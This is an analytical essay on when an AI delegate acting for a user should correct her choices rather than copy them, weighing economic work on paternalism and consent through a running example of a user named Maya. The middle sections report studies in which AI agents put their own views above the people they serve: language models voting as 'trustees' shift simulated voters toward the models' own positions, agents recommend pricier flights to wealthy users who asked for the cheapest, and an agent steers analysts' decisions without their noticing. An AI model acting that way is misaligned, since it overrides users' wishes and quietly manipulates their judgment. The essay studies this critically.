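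The institute's other objection does count against correction. An engine that steers people toward what they would choose if informed and unbiased has to define what that ideal person would choose, so it no longer judges Maya's choices by her own standard. She may not notice, because becoming more rational and becoming more like the engine's model of rationality could feel the same to her. The objection has little force when the engine points out a wrong monthly charge, but much more when it treats her preference for immediate payments as a failure of self-control.

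### Opportunities instead of outcomes

Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, proposes judging economic arrangements without deciding what people really want. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that each person has an interest in having more opportunity to get whatever they might turn out to want, even if their preferences are inconsistent. A person who picks cake one day and fruit the next benefits from being able to have either, and can regard both choices as their own.

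In its simplest form, the standard ranks one set of options above another if the first contains everything in the second and at least one more option. A delegate that finds Maya a third health plan improves her position, and one that hides the Saver plan from her worsens it, even if she would have been better off with the Standard plan. These judgments don't require knowing her true preferences.

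However, a delegate can't just give Maya more options, because its job is to choose one. The standard doesn't rank Blue against Green when both are available. It is more useful as a constraint on how the delegate chooses. The delegate should prefer refundable tickets when they cost little more, keep alternatives open for as long as possible, and make earlier decisions easy to change.

The standard also fits awkwardly with people who want fewer options, such as the many participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment who chose to limit their own use. The chance to set a limit may itself count as an opportunity, but using it removes later opportunities, so anyone who thinks the limits made people better off is relying on something besides how many options they had.

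### What a corrector needs to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) and earlier work that many supposed biases are not irrational, and that even a well-meaning corrector lacks the necessary knowledge. A government that wanted to offset people's biases would have to know what they truly prefer, how strong each bias is, what they already do to control it, how the policy would affect those efforts, how their biases interact, and how people differ.

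Interactions between biases can make a partial correction harmful. Suppose a colleague offers Maya a bet on a football match that wins $150 or loses $100. The true chance of winning is 35%, so the bet loses $12.50 on average. Maya is too optimistic and thinks the chance is 45%, but she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. The bet is worth

0.45 × 150 − 0.55 × 2 × 100 = −42.50

to her, so she rightly refuses. A delegate that removed only the loss aversion would get

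0.45 × 150 − 0.55 × 100 = 12.50

and accept a bad bet. Her two errors had protected her from each other.

A personal delegate has more information about its user than a government does. It serves one person, so differences between people matter less, and it can ask her what she already does to control her spending. It also needs little of this information to correct a plain factual error. To choose Standard, it needs the two tariffs, her electricity use and her wish to pay less, but not the strength of her present bias. The argument against correction therefore gets stronger as the delegate adds more of its own judgment.

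The delegate's deepest gap is that it doesn't know Maya's true preferences, and more data alone won't reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of her behavior fits any goal unless the delegate makes further assumptions. Supporters of nudging reply that someone always has to arrange the options, so doing nothing isn't possible. This applies to the delegate too, because it must enroll Maya in some plan. But having to choose a plan is no reason to think that the delegate's choice corrects hers.

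### How people correct one another

If a delegate has no information about what Maya wants, its developer has to decide what it should assume, and may rely on personal ideals. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested whether people apply their own ideals when they control someone else's options. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants decided which of three payment schemes another person could choose. One menu offered €15 in six months; €3 today plus €10 in six months; or €5 today plus €1 in six months. The participants had nothing to gain from restricting the menu, and could advise against an option without removing it.

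Participants removed the least patient option from another person's menu 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 38% of participants never removed anything. When people restricted a menu, in 65% of cases they said the smaller menu was better for the other person, and in about a quarter they said it was worse.

Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the participants imposed these restrictions simply because they disapproved of impatience. Delaying every payment by a week removes the temptation of immediate money, so participants who wanted to protect others from present bias should have intervened less, but they intervened at least as often.

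Among people who restricted others' menus, those who were more patient themselves imposed more patience. The most patient allowed others about €1 less in immediate payment than the least patient did, on menus where the largest immediate payment was €4 to €6. In the most patient quarter, 29.5% underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% in the least patient quarter.

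Ambuehl and colleagues also made every participant pick a single option for the other person. Participants' own patience strongly predicted their picks, and the result barely changed when the analysis included people who had never removed an option. Because a delegate has to choose for its user, even a developer who opposes paternalism could build their own ideals into it.

Knowing how people felt about their own impatience helped participants somewhat. They imposed more patience on people who said they regretted it than on people who were content with it. A delegate should ask Maya how she feels about taking early payments before treating that choice as a problem.

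### Models asked to serve long-term interests

Language models also have default positions of their own. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and asked four models to vote on policies on their behalf. In one condition, the model predicted how each person would vote, which amounts to copying. In the other, it acted as a trustee, scoring how well the person would fare in the short and long term after a "yes" or a "no". The researchers then combined these scores, varying the weight given to the long term.

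They also asked each model for its own view, with no voter in mind. The table shows how often votes on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, matched that default view.

| Model | Predicting the voter | Serving the voter's long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The shift was uneven across groups. For votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles, agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19% under prediction to nearly 62% under trusteeship. For Democratic profiles, it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

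On five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trusteeship mostly moved votes toward the expert view. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This shift would help justify correction if the models produced it by applying expert knowledge to each voter's interests. The experiment can't show whether they did, because every model's default position already matched the expert view on these subjects, and the models may have just moved votes toward their own position.

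The voters were simulated, so Fulay and colleagues couldn't check whether the predictions matched real people's votes or whether the trustee votes would have served those people's interests. The models are also several generations old. Still, the larger models generally shifted more than the smaller ones, so greater capability alone didn't solve the problem.

The result supports drawing the line between correction and paternalism by how much judgment the correction adds. A voter who is told what researchers know about fluoride still decides how to vote. Deciding what level of immigration would be good for someone requires weighing jobs, culture, fairness and much else, and in this experiment the models seem to have replaced the voter's priorities with their own.

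### Steering that passes for correction

A delegate can also depart from its user's wishes for reasons unrelated to the user's errors. *Et Tu, Brute?* gave 13 agents identical requests from 32 invented users, with the same 200 options each time, and varied the personal information the agents could see. Eight of the 13 systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8's recommendations for wealthy users cost an average of $198 more for a flight and $284 more a month for health insurance than its recommendations for low-income users.

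The agents could work out a user's wealth without a profile by reading emails unrelated to the request. Blocking the financial information removed most of the gap. Blocking other details, such as the user's job, usually didn't, and for GPT-5.5 it widened the insurance gap by 40%.

These gaps don't prove that the agents harmed anyone. Wealthier people may well want better seats, and a human assistant would take a client's budget into account. The evidence is much clearer where users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. The agents rarely mentioned weighing anything against price. A numerical price limit worked better than the word "cheapest" and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models.

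Maya asks her delegate for the cheapest ticket, and it buys a more expensive one for $336. This is plainly a fault if the delegate may only copy her choices. But if it may also correct them, the purchase has an innocent explanation. Perhaps she thinks too much about price when she books and regrets the cramped seat later. People do make that mistake, so she can't dismiss the explanation, and she can't easily test it.

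Even a record of many purchases may not show Maya whether her delegate is steering her. Suppose an honest correcting delegate picks something more expensive than she would have in 10% of purchases, always for a good reason, and a delegate that steers her picks something more expensive in 15%. Over 40 purchases, she should expect about four such choices from the honest delegate and six from the other. But the honest delegate would make six or more about a fifth of the time by chance. If her delegate weren't allowed to correct her choices, she could question the first purchase that was more expensive than the one she would have made.

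Maya's judgment may also weaken as she relies on the delegate. The Cosmos Institute argues that someone who has deferred to a good engine for years is least able to notice when an engine begins to exploit them. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, argue that personalization can harm consumers, especially unsophisticated ones, for the same reason it helps them. A delegate that knows Maya overestimates how often she will go to the gym could use that knowledge to talk her out of an expensive membership or to sell her one.

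The corrections that need the least judgment are also the easiest to check. If the delegate says Standard will save Maya $120 a year, she can check that against her next bills, but she has no similar way to check a claim that she would value comfort more on reflection. An outside tester could still do what *Et Tu, Brute?* did and send the delegate the same request twice, once with signs of her wealth and once without. If only the version with those signs produces the more expensive flight, the delegate is responding to her wealth, whatever bias it claims to be correcting.

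## Letting the user decide what is corrected

Maya could remove much of this guesswork by telling her delegate which of her mistakes to correct. If she asks it to fix her errors about prices, moving her to Standard is no longer paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because she has consented. And if it may correct only the mistakes she has listed, it can't justify booking an expensive flight by claiming to correct some other mistake.

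But this solution relies on her answer, which can depend on wording and timing just as her choices do.

### Four ways to involve the user

Suppose Maya would pick Saver, but the delegate is about to sign her up for Standard. It could do this silently, tell her about it, ask her first, or follow a standing instruction, which is a rule she gave it in advance about which choices it may correct.

| Arrangement | What happens with the tariff | Main weakness |
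|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | The delegate reports only that it has renewed the contract | Maya can't object or notice a pattern |
| Correction with notice | It signs her up for Standard and explains why | Notice comes too late if she can't cancel |
| Asking each time | It explains the charges and waits for her answer | The questions use up time she hoped to save |
| Standing instruction with a right to override | It applies her rule, "fix my mistakes about prices", and she can reverse the result | She has to foresee the cases, and the rule can go out of date |

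If the delegate stays silent, Maya has to judge it by its results, and an experiment at Anthropic suggests that people find this hard. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold people's goods in a market on the company's Slack, and nobody approved the deals. In some runs, some people had agents based on Claude Haiku, a weaker model, and the rest had Claude Opus. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the weaker agents got worse prices, but their users thought the deals were just as fair (4.06, against 4.05 for Opus). Of the 28 people who had both kinds of agent in different runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one.

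These people could see what they had bought and sold, but not what a better agent would have got for them. A useful notice should therefore include the alternative, such as "I chose Standard, at $720 a year. You would probably have picked Saver, at $840." It should also arrive while Maya can still change the result. She may be able to cancel an electricity contract, but the delegate has to tell her about a non-refundable ticket before paying for it.

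People say they want something between being asked each time and giving a standing instruction. In the US survey described earlier, respondents tended to want a person to keep oversight or the final say. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them on household energy. At the start, all of them favored an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, although some expected to allow it more freedom as they came to trust it. One participant, who said "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs", would have happily let AI find the best one.

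Fell later asked participants how the finished agents might be used, for example in managing the person's own home energy or in academic research. Most preferred to give general consent, be told about each use and be able to opt out, which is close to a standing instruction with notice and a right to override. But the question was about kinds of use, not individual decisions, so the answers don't show that people no longer wanted to approve each choice.

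### A choice between choices

A standing instruction has to cover Maya's health insurance as well as her electricity. Suppose the delegate asks her whether to go by the page with the "current plan" label or the page without it. Bernheim and Rangel considered asking people which of their choices should count, and found no way to justify it by choices alone. In their framework, a choice between two choice situations is another choice situation. Its menu contains everything on the original menus, and its frame includes the way the delegate asks. If Maya says "go by the page without the label", she has chosen Green over Blue again, in a new frame.

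Adding this choice to the record doesn't help the delegate rank the plans. Maya still picked Blue on the labeled page, so under P* neither plan ranks above the other. Her answer can determine the ranking only if the delegate also discards the choice she made with the label. To justify that, it has to assume that choices about choices outrank ordinary ones. It could ask Maya whether they do, but her reply would be another choice, and Bernheim and Rangel see no logical place to stop.

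Asking Maya more questions may not produce consistent answers. She might trust her evening choices over her lunchtime ones, her weekend choices over her evening ones, and her lunchtime choices over her weekend ones. Bernheim and Rangel point out that such answers can form a cycle, and that each level of answers can contradict the one below it.

The delegate can at least check whether Maya's answer to the new question also depends on how it is asked. It could ask her at lunch and again on a free evening, mentioning her current plan only one of those times. If she always tells it to ignore the label, a skeptic can still object that her answers about pages shouldn't outrank her choices on them, but the delegate has a consistent instruction, which it lacked before. If her answer changes with the wording, the delegate has conflicting instructions as well as conflicting choices.

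Asking the user about facts also helps. If Maya says she didn't see Green's premium, the delegate can set that choice aside as a mistake without deciding whether one kind of choice outranks another.

### Consent as permission

The regress is a problem if Maya's answer is supposed to reveal which plan is better for her, but much less of one if her answer gives the delegate permission. A patient's consent makes it permissible for a surgeon to operate, even though it doesn't prove that the operation will do her good. Without her consent, operating might be impermissible even if it were clearly in her interest.

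In the same way, Maya can authorize her delegate to ignore the label without showing that she chooses better when the label is missing. The delegate can then stop after one question, because it only needs to know whether she has authorized this.

This is a good reply to the regress, but the user has to understand what she is permitting and be able to refuse, just as a surgeon has to explain an operation and let the patient decline it. If a developer ships a delegate with "correct my biases" already switched on, many users will leave the setting alone, much as many employees stay in the default pension arrangement. If Maya never looked at the setting, the delegate has little more authority to correct her biases than if she had said nothing.

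The permission also has to be specific. "Correct my biases" could cover the tariff, the coin bet, the night train and her dislike of a hotel chain that pays the developer a commission. She can't meaningfully agree to all this unless she knows what the delegate counts as a bias. A better request would describe one kind of choice and its consequences: "When you ask for money now, may I wait for a larger payment if you planned to wait? You would sometimes go a month without money you wanted." She should also be able to withdraw the permission, if necessary after a short delay, as with the limit on her video app.

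Having a user's permission to choose doesn't mean the delegate knows what the user wants. If Maya understands both health plans but her choice still depends on how the page presents them, the delegate can pick one with her permission, but it can't claim to have found the one she really wanted.

### Rules people accept and then break

If Maya authorizes corrections, the delegate needs to know whether she would stand by them in a real case. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied a very similar question with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each person first saw six abstract rules for choosing between lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine their choice or to choose themselves, and this decision could affect their pay.

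They then chose between actual lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Finally, each person saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

On average, about 85% of people accepted each rule. Only 11% accepted a reversed version, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", so they weren't just agreeing to everything. But people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. A delegate that copied their choices would therefore have broken rules they wanted it to follow.

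The table shows what people did about these conflicts. The last two rows come from a separate online experiment with 500 people. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people made changes that fit none of the columns.

| Rule | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your choice | 78% | 2% | 19% |
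| If you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| The reverse of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

When someone changes a choice to fit a rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choice as a mistake by that person's own standard. Overall, people were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule. This supports designing a delegate that shows Maya her inconsistencies and offers to fix them.

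The results are much less clear for the Allais pattern, which breaks the independence rule. Under this rule, adding the same chance of some other result to both options shouldn't change which one a person picks. Maya broke it by taking the certain $30 in one choice and the 20% chance of $40 in the other. In the laboratory, 83% of people accepted the rule in the abstract, but when their choices conflicted with it, they changed those choices only about a third of the time. The most common response was to keep both the rule and the conflicting choices.

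The online results are a further reason for doubt. People who had accepted the *reverse* of independence changed their choices to fit it as often as others changed theirs to fit independence. The reversed rule is hard to defend as a principle, so some of these revisions probably came from confusion or from a habit of following a rule they had already accepted. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%).

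Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data rule by rule in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The first two individual rules in the table were the only ones for which people revised their choices significantly more often to fit the real rule than to fit its reverse. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about removing an option, and got the same pattern with a smaller effect. They suspect that people have trouble recognizing when they break the more complicated rules. If so, failing to revise a choice doesn't show that the person endorses it.

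In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) came close to asking people whether a delegate should correct them. They offered people a "choice assistant" that would apply a rule for them. They left out absurd, reversed versions of the rules because these might make the ordinary ones look better. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules.

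| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%. By the usual standard, Lottery 1 is better. But someone who picks it and sees the number 90 gets nothing and knows that the other lottery would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with stakes a third as large, in pounds, 42% of people chose Lottery 2.

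Depending on the rule, between about 40% and more than 80% of people wanted the assistant to choose for them. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later endorsed the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and kept breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could also classify almost half of the participants, and 52% of these intentionally broke at least one rule.

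The experiment didn't test independence, but other researchers have. According to Bayle and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse found in 2024 that people kept breaking the rule even after reading Savage's argument for it. Herweg and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Benjamin and others in which people who saw related choices together tended to make them consistent with independence.

How a delegate explains a conflict may therefore matter. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) broke each inconsistency into steps small enough to be self-evident before letting people reconsider. A delegate could do the same with Maya's two lottery choices.

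Together, these experiments don't justify correcting the Allais pattern by default, or when a user has accepted the independence rule only in the abstract. The delegate should show Maya an actual conflict between the rule and one of her choices, then follow her decision. If she keeps both, the delegate has no instruction to correct her.

None of this evidence bears directly on loss aversion, because the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment paid between $0 and $30, so nobody could lose money. But the delegate could borrow the method. It could ask Maya whether she wants to judge bets by their effect on her total savings. If she does, it could show her any bet she refused when it was described as a gain or loss but accepted when it was described as a change in her savings. If she revises the refusal, she has given the delegate a reason to treat it as a mistake. If she refuses both versions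 of a bet, she hasn't broken the rule.

### How much an endorsement is worth

People may also approve of a delegate that doesn't represent them well. In the lottery study, Ellis and Huang had subjects pick which agent would choose for them, the one that saw their past choices or the one that saw their prompt. *Should I State or Should I Show?* reports that most subjects picked the agent they thought was better, but they overestimated the difference between the two and were often wrong about which was better. The share who picked the better agent was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing.

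This was a hard test because the agents' average match rates were so close, and the two did equally well for about a quarter of people. Picking the worse agent would often have made little difference. Still, people had just written the prompt and made the choices themselves, and they couldn't tell which described them better.

Fell's participants had more contact with their agents and were more confident. They corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own, and revised the description when the answers differed too much. Afterward, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well.

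Fell then gave the participants and their agents new scenarios to answer separately. Agreement ranged from almost complete for some people to almost none for others. Participants sometimes chose "neither", but the agents always took a side. One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it.

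Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen only mismatches they could fix, and had no way to notice that everyone's agents leaned in the same direction. Some also moved toward the agent's position because they thought it had put things better than they had. With only 12 people, the study can't show how common this is. Participants' views on unfamiliar energy policies may also have shifted between the interview and the survey, which would explain part of the disagreement. But the process is close to what a careful developer might do to get Maya's approval, and it could leave her more confident without making the delegate much more accurate.

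The agent's own opinion may have an even larger effect. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts. Each used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory program for a farming cooperative that Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes as fictional. The analysts had to make four decisions about the analysis, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and then recommend whether to continue the program.

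Each decision had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know this. On the four analytical decisions, they went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant it had no influence. Even when an analyst had already taken a side, the agent's view strongly affected whether they switched. Its view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect that could have been chance, but its views on the earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations.

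Afterward, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work.

The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent, because both answers were reasonable and the agent gave good arguments. But Maya's choice between Blue and Green is also between two reasonable answers. If her delegate says that the label is distorting her judgment and recommends ignoring it, she will probably agree. She might have agreed just as readily if it had said that the label was a useful reminder. The delegate would then have her permission to go ahead, but would have learned almost nothing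 about what she prefers.

The delegate can reduce its influence by asking for her view before giving its own and presenting the case for each answer at similar length. A developer can also measure the influence as the trial did, by randomizing which answer the delegate favors in tests with volunteers and seeing how often their instructions change with it. If most instructions change, the developer shouldn't treat them as evidence that users wanted the correction.

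### When to ask

The delegate also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. By the rule for factual errors, copying Maya has an expected loss of p × B and correcting her has one of (1 − p) × L, where p is the chance that a correction is right, B her gain if it is and L her loss if it isn't. The delegate's best guess is whichever has the smaller loss, so a question that costs her c and would settle the matter is worth asking when

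c < the smaller of p × B and (1 − p) × L.

Maya can take the refund as $100 now or $110 in a month. As before, waiting gains her $10 if she is present-biased and costs her $23 if she is simply impatient. Suppose she would pay $3 to avoid being asked.

| How sure the delegate is that she is biased | Expected loss from taking $100 | Expected loss from waiting | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
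| 20% | $2.00 | $18.40 | Take the $100 |
| 60% | $6.00 | $9.20 | Ask |
| 70% | $7.00 | $6.90 | Ask |
| 90% | $9.00 | $2.30 | Wait for the $110 |

If the delegate is between 30% and 87% sure that she is biased, it should ask her. It should never ask if the question would cost her more than about $7, because the expected loss from guessing is never higher than that. If the refund were ten times as large, the losses would be too, and a $3 question would nearly always be worth asking.

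This assumes that Maya's answer is always right. Suppose instead that it correctly identifies what would serve her only 80% of the time, whichever explanation is true. If the delegate is 60% sure that she is biased, asking and following her answer still leaves an expected loss of

0.2 × (6.00 + 9.20) = $3.04.

Asking therefore saves $2.96, slightly less than the $3 it costs. If her answers are right only 60% of the time, the expected loss is $6.08, and the delegate would do better to take the $100 without asking. An answer that mostly repeats the delegate's own suggestion is no more useful.

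Frequent questions may also make the answers worse. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity for a rule and 65% at the last. The main experiment showed a smaller increase, from 31% to 40%, which could have been due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck think people were getting tired. If a delegate asks about every refund, its user might therefore be saying "yes" without thinking by the tenth question.

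A standing instruction helps because one question covers many choices. If Maya gets six such offers a year, asking her about each one costs her $18 in total, while one longer conversation about all of them might cost her $10. The instruction is then better in the first year if she loses less than $8 from offers it doesn't fit, such as one that arrives the week her boiler breaks. The delegate can limit those losses by still asking about unusually large amounts and by checking once a year whether she wants to keep the instruction.

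The formula treats a question only as a way to get information, but Maya may also want to make some decisions herself. If she enjoys comparing hotels for a holiday, c is negative and the delegate should ask even when it is almost certain of her answer. Her past choices may suggest that she would accept either the Blue or the Green health plan and lose nothing if the delegate guessed wrongly between them. It should still ask, unless she has told it not to, because she makes the decision only once and will live with the plan for a year.
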